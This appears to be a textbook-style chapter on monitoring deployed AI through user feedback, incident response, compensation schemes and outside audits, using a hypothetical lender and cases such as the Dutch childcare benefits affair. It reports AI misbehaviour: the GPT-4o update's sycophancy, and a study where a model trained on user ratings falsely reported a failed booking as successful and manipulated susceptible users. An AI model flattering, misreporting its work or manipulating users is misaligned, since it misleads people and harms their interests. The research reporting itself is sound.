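An appeal can correct one decision, but people also have problems they can't appeal. Suppose a customer asks the lender's chat assistant whether skipping the December payment will affect their credit record, and the assistant wrongly replies that it won't. The log shows a polite answer and the customer's thanks, so the lender learns of the mistake only if the customer complains in February about the mark on their record.

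Logs record what a system did, but often not whether it was right or what happened next. User feedback can provide this information and reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI scribes, which write up doctors' appointments. Reports from clinicians could reveal that a scribe makes mistakes mainly about medicines that patients take on a schedule, a pattern that an overall accuracy figure would hide.

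| Kind of feedback | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | a sudden change in how much users like the answers | they give no reason, and users may like a wrong answer |
| Free-text reports | what went wrong and why it mattered | staff need time to read and group them |
| Support tickets | problems bad enough for someone to ask for help | staff may file them as billing or technical problems |
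| Complaints from people who are not users | harm to applicants, relatives or people an output mentions | these people may not know the system exists |
| Reports from outside researchers | weaknesses that ordinary use rarely exposes | researchers may fear losing their accounts or being sued |

People who don't use a system sometimes notice harm that its users can't see. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe a hypothetical report in which someone says a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The partner would probably have given the chatbot a thumbs-up rating.

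### Making the channel easy to find

Researchers in Berkeley and at eBay inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*). When the others offered a list of problems to choose from, the list always included poor quality, such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Most of the products did not explain what would happen to the feedback or who would see it.

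The researchers also tested a prototype form with 13 eBay users. All noticed the thumbs icons below an AI's answer, but some who had to report something serious, such as a harmful answer, didn't use them because they thought the icons were just for voting. Instead, they looked for a "report" option or customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a separate "Report a problem" option alongside the thumbs. With so few participants, all of them eBay users, the test can identify confusing designs but can't be used to estimate how many people each one confuses.

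The lender should also print a phone number and address in its refusal letters, because applicants never see the loan officer's screen.

### From receipt to closure

The lender might handle the complaint about the December payment in six steps.

1. **Capture the evidence.** The form attaches the question, the answer, the time and the versions of the model and its instructions, and shows the customer what it will send.
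2. **Sort by severity.** Staff ask how bad the harm is, whether it is continuing and how many people it could affect. Wrong advice about credit records needs attention the same day, while a complaint about the assistant's tone can wait a week.
3. **Send it to an owner.** A named person gets the report and a deadline, and has to give a reason for closing it.
4. **Look for clusters.** Staff find five similar complaints, then search the logs and find the same wrong answer in 240 conversations.
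5. **Fix the cause.** An engineer corrects the help page that the assistant was quoting and tests the question again. Staff contact all 240 customers.
6. **Tell the person who reported it.** The customer learns what the lender found and changed, or why it changed nothing.

Many reporting systems don't specifically ask for the information developers need to fix a flaw. AI developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and where the user was. Most of the 12 reporting systems compared in the resulting paper, *FLARE-AI*, ask only for the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box.

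Staff can missort complaints when they don't understand why something is harmful. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people filed 164 reports about generative AI, and other participants checked them. On average, about 80% of the checkers could see why the reporter found the output harmful. For a few reports, most checkers could not, although everyone on the research team could. Someone who knows the customer's language or circumstances should read a complaint before the lender dismisses it as trivial.

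Staff can also answer every complaint well and still miss a pattern across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, whose administrators look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine. Sixty reports of chest pain from young men may justify an investigation, even though a single report proves little.

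### Who complains

Complaint counts are a poor guide to which group a system serves worse. Suppose a system has 10,000 users in each of two groups and makes a mistake for 5% of each group. The 500 affected users in one group may still file more complaints than the 500 in the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who get a wrong answer | 500 | 500 |
| Share of them who complain | 10% | 5% |
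| Complaints | 50 | 25 |

Suppose a lender's AI assistant gives wrong answers equally often to two groups of customers of the same size, but group A complains about 1 in 10 of them and group B about 1 in 20. A lender that looked only at complaints would conclude that the assistant fails group A twice as often. Equal numbers of complaints would be more worrying, because 50 from each group would represent 500 wrong answers for group A and 1,000 for group B. People in group B might complain less because they are less confident writing in English, or because complaining has never helped them before.

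Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, give a formula that separates harm from the habit of reporting it:

relative risk = (group's share of reports ÷ its share of users) ÷ (group's reporting rate ÷ overall reporting rate)

Relative risk is a group's error rate divided by the average error rate, and the reporting rate is the number of reports per error. Group A has half the users but sends two-thirds of the complaints, so its share of complaints is 1.33 times its share of users. Its reporting rate is 10%, compared with 7.5% overall, so it is also 1.33 times the average. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a relative risk of 1, so group A's error rate equals the average.

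The lender knows the first ratio but not the second, so it has to assume a limit on the second. If it assumes that no group reports more than 1.33 times as readily as average, and wants an alarm only when a group's error rate is at least 20% above average, it should set the alarm at 1.6 (1.2 × 1.33) times the group's share of users. Group A, at 1.33, would not trigger it. But the method does little to protect groups that rarely complain. If the assistant failed group B twice as often as group A and each group sent 50 complaints, group B's first ratio would be 1 and would not trigger the alarm.

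The researchers tested the method on American mortgage applications from 2019, using simulated complaints. They looked for groups in which unusually many people were refused despite healthy finances. When everyone who was refused complained and the threshold for flagging a group was 1.2, their preferred version of the test needed an average of 519 complaints to flag a group. The rate of such refusals in the flagged groups was 65% above average. With a threshold of 1.8, the test needed almost 10,000 complaints. A faster version did badly when the people with the worst finances complained most. With a threshold of 1.6, the groups it flagged were on average only 5% worse off than everyone else.

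Better data on which users don't complain would help more than a better formula. The lender could ask 1,000 randomly chosen users in each group whether the assistant had given them a wrong answer. If everyone replied and had noticed every mistake, about 50 in each group would say yes, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The survey would then be precise enough to rule out the two-to-one difference that the complaints suggest.

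Customers don't notice every mistake, however. Staff already grade a random sample of conversations for monitoring, and the lender can compare the errors in that sample with the complaints to work out each group's reporting rate. It would then know that a complaint from group A stands for about 10 errors and one from group B for about 20, until people's reporting habits change.

Community groups can reach people whom surveys miss. A debt advice charity, for example, may hear from customers who would never write to a lender. Working with these groups is a good way to discover new problems, but it also changes who reports. If the charity brings in 40 more complaints from group B, the lender shouldn't conclude that its service to group B has got worse.

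### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers to prompts and scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

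The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The ratings were therefore probably only one of several causes, though OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of each change.

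Before release, the model generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. It released the model because the users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

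The trial with users had a more basic weakness. OpenAI measures thumbs ratings, among other things, in such trials, and it had just used the same kind of data in training, so a model that had learned to get good ratings would naturally do well on that measure.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon posted examples of the model's behaviour online, including some in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

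OpenAI then announced several changes:

- problems with a model's behaviour or personality can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good
- tests before release will include sycophancy
- some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback
- the company will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations
- training will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
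- users will be able to choose between several default personalities.

The first of these deals most directly with the decision that went wrong. Letting users choose a personality may help less, because people who like flattery can choose a flattering one.

Dai, Raji and colleagues think OpenAI acted quickly partly because the problem was easy to share. It affected all kinds of users, and the examples were often funny or shocking. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, but these reports drew no comparable public response. The researchers acknowledge that those cases were harder to fix, since many had begun before the April update and restoring an old version would not have solved them. Still, a company that relies on social media for complaints is more likely to hear about problems that are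 easy to share.

### Training on users' approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described worse behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users gave bad ratings when it reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

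In another task, users described temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A test on typical users would have missed this. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

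These users were simulated, and the researchers had planted clues about which ones were gullible. Studies with real people support the more modest claim that approval and quality can diverge. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted a sycophantic model more and preferred it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an assistant designed to be objective lower on average than the ordinary version, both for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and for trust (3.73 versus 4.26).

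It is less clear that human ratings in general teach models to flatter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) concluded that models probably flatter partly because people prefer sycophantic answers. Researchers at Meta have since found a weaker and less consistent effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of people's choices between answers and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

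| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | paid workers playing the part of users | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | members of the public comparing models | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, and agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morality and relationships. Of the three groups, these voters are probably the most similar to people rating a live product, so the average figures may understate the danger of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

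Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that information about the user can add to the problem, as ratings do. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory had contributed in some cases.

Ratings still help the lender choose which answers to examine. It should check a sample of answers with a thumbs-up as well as those with a thumbs-down, because the customer who was told that skipping a payment was harmless would have been pleased with the answer.

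### Reports from outside researchers

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security weaknesses, and many AI companies have extended these programmes to their models. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% pay for valid reports, 16% accept reports under a published policy without paying, and 8% give only a contact address. The remaining 36% have no public channel, and only 18% of all vendors mention AI problems specifically.

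Even companies that mention AI often exclude the problems that ordinary users are most likely to meet.

| Problem | Times policies accept it | Times policies exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
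| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies give reasons for these exclusions. Google, for example, points out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The exclusions make sense for a security team, but they can leave no one responsible for fairness problems. A researcher who finds that an assistant gives worse advice to people who write in African American English has not found a security flaw. The lender should therefore tell researchers where to send such findings and assign someone outside the security team to read them.

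Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a system thoroughly may break its terms of use. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI but only 18% of the others.

Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know about existing channels for reporting flaws, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared have between 7 and 53 fields to fill in, and only three allow anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even though one flaw can affect several companies' models. Someone who finds such a flaw may have to complete a different form for each company.

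In 2025 a group that also included Longpre proposed a common process for disclosing flaws, with a sample form and a definition of "flaw" that covers other undesirable effects as well as security problems. FLARE-AI is a working tool based on this approach. Its form has six required fields, and it can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities instead. Longpre and colleagues consider safe harbours essential, but companies or legislators would have to provide them. The researchers have yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

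There is little evidence on how often companies answer reports. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI commit to a response time, compared with 31% of the others, but they did not measure how often companies reply. Some policies promise an answer within 90 days, while others promise one only "as soon as possible". They also cite Boucher and colleagues, who reported a weakness in several commercial language systems, received little response and found that most of the suppliers did not fix it at the time. The lender could make its own record easier to check by publishing how many reports it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how many lead to a fix.

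## Responding to incidents and compensating people

An incident is an event in which a deployed system harmed someone or nearly did. The first sign can be a monitoring alarm, a cluster of complaints or a researcher's report. The operator then has to stop the harm and repair it, and the repair usually takes much longer.

Suppose the lender updates its input code, and the new version reads weekly pay as monthly pay. Someone who earns $900 a week now appears to earn $900 a month. About 30% of applicants in group B get weekly pay, compared with 5% in group A, so the fault lowers scores mainly in group B. The approval rate there falls from 50.4% to about 41%. The monthly check raises an alarm after four weeks, and the analyst takes two more weeks to find the cause while the system keeps running.

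### Confirming and containing the harm

The lender could have rerun its fixed set of old applications and confirmed within a day that its own software was at fault. That would have justified containment, even before anyone knew the exact cause. In this example, the fault leads to 160 wrong refusals over six weeks, about 53 of them after the alarm.

| Action | At the lender | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
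| Restrict the system | hold every refusal until a loan officer has checked it | about 300 applicants a week have to wait |
| Switch to manual decisions | officers decide every application | with four officers, the queue grows by 2,400 a month |
| Roll back | return to the previous input code | no help if the fault is in the incoming data |
| Shut down | make no decisions | all 920 or so weekly applicants wait |

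If the groups differ by race or sex, US law would not let the lender hold refusals only for group B, so the lender has to hold them all. Four officers can decide 1,600 applications a month, which is enough to cover the roughly 1,280 refusals. They need to check each applicant's income against their payslips, because the officers' screens show the same wrong figure that the model used.

Stopping a system can also hurt people. The fault in the lender's system causes about 27 wrong refusals a week. Shutting the system down would make about 35 people wait a week for each wrong refusal it prevented, while holding back refusals would make about 11 wait. A rollback would delay nobody, and the lender can use the same old applications to test whether it works. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's instructions, which was quicker, and then rolled the model back.

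Deciding whether to switch off a faulty system can be hard for a hospital. If a fault makes a sepsis model miss a third of the cases it used to catch, switching it off would lose the other two-thirds too. The hospital would probably do better to keep the alerts, warn staff that patients without an alert may still have sepsis, and add manual checks. The decision is much easier for a system that cuts off welfare payments, because the agency can switch it off and keep paying people while it investigates. Operators should settle such questions before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running.

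### Finding the people affected

Before rolling back the faulty code, the lender should copy it and the logs and suspend any routine deletion. It should also leave the wrong incomes in the original records and store the corrections separately. Otherwise nobody could later establish which code and data the system had used.

The analyst searches the lender's decision records for applications handled by the new code in which the income used differs from the income received. The analyst then reruns those applications with the correct income, using the model and cut-off from the time of the original decision.

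| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in six weeks | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Wrong income | 220 | 330 |
| Refused, but approved in the rerun | 60 | 100 |
| Approved, but at too high an interest rate | 40 | 35 |
| Refused both times | 53 | 164 |
| Approved both times at the same rate | 67 | 31 |

The alarm was about group B, but searching only group B would have missed 60 of the 160 people wrongly refused. The 217 people whom the lender would have refused anyway also need a new letter, because the old one may have given low income as the reason when the real reason was debt. Some applicants may have withdrawn when an officer questioned their income. The lender can't identify them all from its records, so it should also write to people with weekly pay who withdrew during the six weeks.

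### Correcting the cases and finding the cause

The letter should explain what went wrong and ask as little of the person as possible. If the lender invites the 160 people to apply again and 40% do, the other 96 get nothing. It can instead send all 160 an approved offer that stays open for three months. For the 75 people who are paying too much, it can lower the rate and refund the difference without waiting for them to ask.

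Some people who were wrongly refused a car loan will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. On a $12,000 loan over four years, paying 14% interest instead of 9% costs about $1,400 more, which the lender can calculate and pay. An applicant who lost a job because they couldn't buy a car has lost far more, but would find it harder to prove. The lender could quickly pay everyone affected a fixed sum and let those with larger losses claim the rest.

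Beyond the engineer's misreading of the pay field, the investigation should establish why no test included weekly pay, why the lender took four weeks to notice the error, and why nobody restricted the system after the alarm. Each answer suggests a different repair, such as adding weekly pay to the stress tests or checking the average income in each group every day. The lender should then publish the dates, the cause, the number of people affected in each group, and the share who have received a remedy.

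### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government has spent more than five years compensating parents whom its tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters. The authority paid childcare benefits and demanded them back from parents it thought were not entitled to them. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

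The model influenced whom the authority checked, but much of the harm came from what the authority did next. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing receipt, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Staff also investigated entire childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers. Removing nationality from the model's inputs would only have changed which families went through this process.

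The compensation scheme does not separate harm caused by the model from harm caused by the policy. In July 2026, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) listed five signs that officials had been biased against a parent, including stopping the benefit without an individual assessment and cutting it over the slightest irregularity. Selection by the model is not one of the five, so the number of recognised victims does not measure how many people the model harmed.

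Most of the pressure to uncover the harm came from outside the authority. The lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the cases of parents at one agency whose payments had stopped in 2014, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions, and the government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation.

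Palmen (2026), in *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, the government's progress report, gives these figures for the end of 2025.

| | |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Payments of at least €30,000 | 43,301 |
| Average award | about €40,400 |
| Objections filed | 19,903 |
| Objections closed | 11,200 |

The formula includes 25% of the amount the parent lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. For a parent who lost €20,000 and had problems for ten years, these two parts come to €15,000. Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000 in total. According to official answers to parliament, reproduced on berthub.eu, the total paid by the end of 2025 was more than €1.7 billion.

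The government began with a quick check of each application, followed by a full assessment in which parents could tell their story. The full assessment recognised about 14,740 parents whom the quick check had missed, a third of all recognised victims. A lender that searched only its own records could miss people in the same way.

The scheme may also have paid people it should not have. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources, that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and that this slowed help for others. Palmen calls the account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about old mailing records, which show that the authority sent a standard letter but not whether or how the parent replied. Palmen has refused to repeat the assessments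 because it would alarm parents and cause further delay. With better records, the government might have settled the question without asking parents to go through the assessments again.

Parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim for further damage, and these claims are now the main source of delay. The ministry had received just over 20,000 by June 1, 2026, and expects about 26,000. A committee used to assess each claim individually, but the ministry estimated that this would take another ten to twenty years, so it moved parents to two quicker routes. Parents can enter their losses on a government website that uses fixed amounts, or tell their story to a foundation, which works out the damage. Parents who need a more exact calculation can still ask for one, but they must provide evidence of the cause and size of the loss.

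Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that parents can get an offer within a month through the website or in about three months through the foundation, but four in five choose the foundation. In September the foundation was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. At that rate it would close about 4,500 claims by then, instead of more than 10,000. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government now expects to miss the target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

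The courts have not been able to speed this up much. Parents can claim penalty payments when a decision is late, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these payments were no longer an effective incentive. The number of people with claims may also grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a November ruling by a court in The Hague that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

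The affair supports paying fixed sums first, because assessing tens of thousands of claims individually proved unworkable. But most parents with further losses preferred to tell their story to a person, even though it took longer. The lender has only 160 wrong refusals to deal with, so it can phone everyone affected.

### What the EU's AI Act requires operators and suppliers to report

Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to

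- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The lender's fault might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights if groups A and B differ by ethnicity, because EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in services. But a provider could argue that a mistake about weekly pay is not discrimination, or that its own model worked as designed. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized many of the terms as vague or undefined. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025 to clarify them.

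Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The time limit starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If the lender's alarm counted as awareness, 14 of the 15 days would have passed before the analyst found the cause. A provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

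Article 73 takes effect on August 2, 2026, but for credit models the duty to report will probably start in practice on December 2, 2027, with the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as a systemic risk, have had a separate duty to report since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists similar deadlines for them, plus a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These suppliers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

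### What the public databases count

Two public databases collect incidents from many countries. The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms from deployed AI, and anyone can submit a report. Its incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles and listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in 2026.

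The OECD's figure is twelve times as high mainly because the two counts use different methods and criteria. The OECD's monitor includes hazards, which could lead to harm but have not yet done so. One recent entry is a lawsuit by a Dutch data company over the use of its product database to train ChatGPT.

Even within one database, entries can represent very different amounts of harm. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers Discord's moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Another covers a couple who received a request for money with an AI-made picture of their missing puppy.

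The count also depends on where the editors look. Of the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around its election and then searched older coverage in the local press. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. Some incidents are also added years after they happen. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

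This makes trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more interest from journalists. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Harms like the lender's are especially likely to be missing from the databases. Only 13 of the 148 new incidents fall under the headings for economic harms and for public-sector power and automated institutional decisions, compared with 27 for scams. Scam victims usually find out and may talk to a reporter, while an applicant who is wrongly refused has no reason to suspect the software. The lender can still use the databases to find faults to test for.

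### Comparison with aviation and medical devices

Aviation has much better conditions for learning from incidents, and American medical-device reporting has some of them.

| Condition | Aviation | Medical devices in the US | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | accidents and serious incidents | deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | some systems and places |
| Near misses | confidential reports from crew and others | malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if repeated | mostly voluntary |
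| Protection for people who report | often, for unintentional violations | limited | no general protection |
| Independent investigation | specialist public bodies | the regulator can investigate | no general equivalent |
| Measure of use | flights and flying hours | often unknown | usually unknown to outsiders |

In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it did not involve a crime or an accident. An engineer at the lender who admitted to misreading the pay field would have no such protection, and the lender's lawyers might prefer to have no written record of the mistake.

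Aviation authorities use flight counts to calculate accident rates. The FDA receives many reports about medical devices but warns that these reports cannot show how often a device causes harm, partly because the agency doesn't know how often people use the device. AI incident databases have the same problem. If the lender reported its 160 wrong refusals together with the 5,500 applications it had handled, others could compare its 2.9% rate with their own.

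Aviation also has agreed methods of investigation, whereas Rao and colleagues report that AI practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor incidents. Copying aviation's rules would not be enough, because they depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. Crews and passengers usually notice a near collision, but a lender has to search its own records to find applications it wrongly refused, and a duty to report incidents gives it no reason to search.

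## Outside audits and enforcement

An outside auditor can look for wrong decisions that a lender has no incentive to look for. The access the lender gives the auditor mostly determines what the auditor can establish.

### Levels of access

| What the auditor can use | What they could find at the lender | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs only | refusal letters without specific reasons, gaps in published approval rates | anything the lender does not publish |
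| Queries to the system | whether changing a name or address changes the score | who really applies, and what loan officers do with the score |
| Records of real cases | approval rates and missed payments in each group | the cause of a gap |
| The model, code and staff | the faulty line of code, and who chose the cut-off and why | whether refused applicants would have repaid |

The lender's system misread weekly pay as monthly pay. An auditor who could only query the system could find this fault by entering the same income as $900 a week and as $3,900 a month, but only if they thought to try it. With the lender's records, they could see that group B's approval rate fell after the new code went live. With the code and an hour of the engineer's time, they could explain why.

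However, auditors who inspect a model still need to examine its results. The company pymetrics scores job applicants on how they play online games. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact, which means much lower selection rates for some groups. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Both findings can be right, because a model that satisfies a constraint in training may not satisfy it among later applicants.

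To protect trade secrets, suppliers often refuse to give auditors full access. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) mention a compromise in which auditors run any tests they like remotely without seeing the model's parameters. Auditors who can only submit queries can save effort by using the sequential tests described earlier, which stop once the evidence is strong enough.

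### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The audited organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a serious problem may lose next year's contract. An organisation can also hire several auditors and publish only the best result, known as "opinion shopping". Suppose the lender's true ratio of selection rates is 0.76, and each auditor draws a separate sample with a margin of error of 0.08. One audit has a 16% chance of producing a ratio of 0.8 or more by luck. If the lender commissions four audits, there is a 50% chance that at least one will.

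An experiment in pollution control provides evidence that these arrangements matter. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment method alone mattered.

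Researchers can also protect their independence by contract. Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics barred the company from editing, restricting or vetoing their research, although they had to keep some company information confidential.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires the auditor.

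The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The main result is the impact ratio, which is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. This is the same as the four-fifths ratio.

The law doesn't require the ratio to reach 0.8 or any other level. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that ratio, though the employer may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

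The required calculations don't cover age, disability or pregnancy, so an audit could satisfy the law and contain nothing relevant to the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. Auditors are allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They also don't have to check whether the tool rejected qualified people, so the audit contains no true or false positive rates.

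The law also doesn't specify how much access the auditor must have. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify problems with the law's data requirements, its metrics and the groups it covers. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for complying with the law, so they are unlikely to oppose audits in general.

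### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software, and its score counts for 40% of each hiring decision. The law does not apply to the first employer if an interview counts for the other 60%, but it applies to the second if an interview and a written test count for 30% each. Outsiders can't see these weights, and employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them.

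In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. The sample consisted largely of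 employers that recruit Cornell students, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

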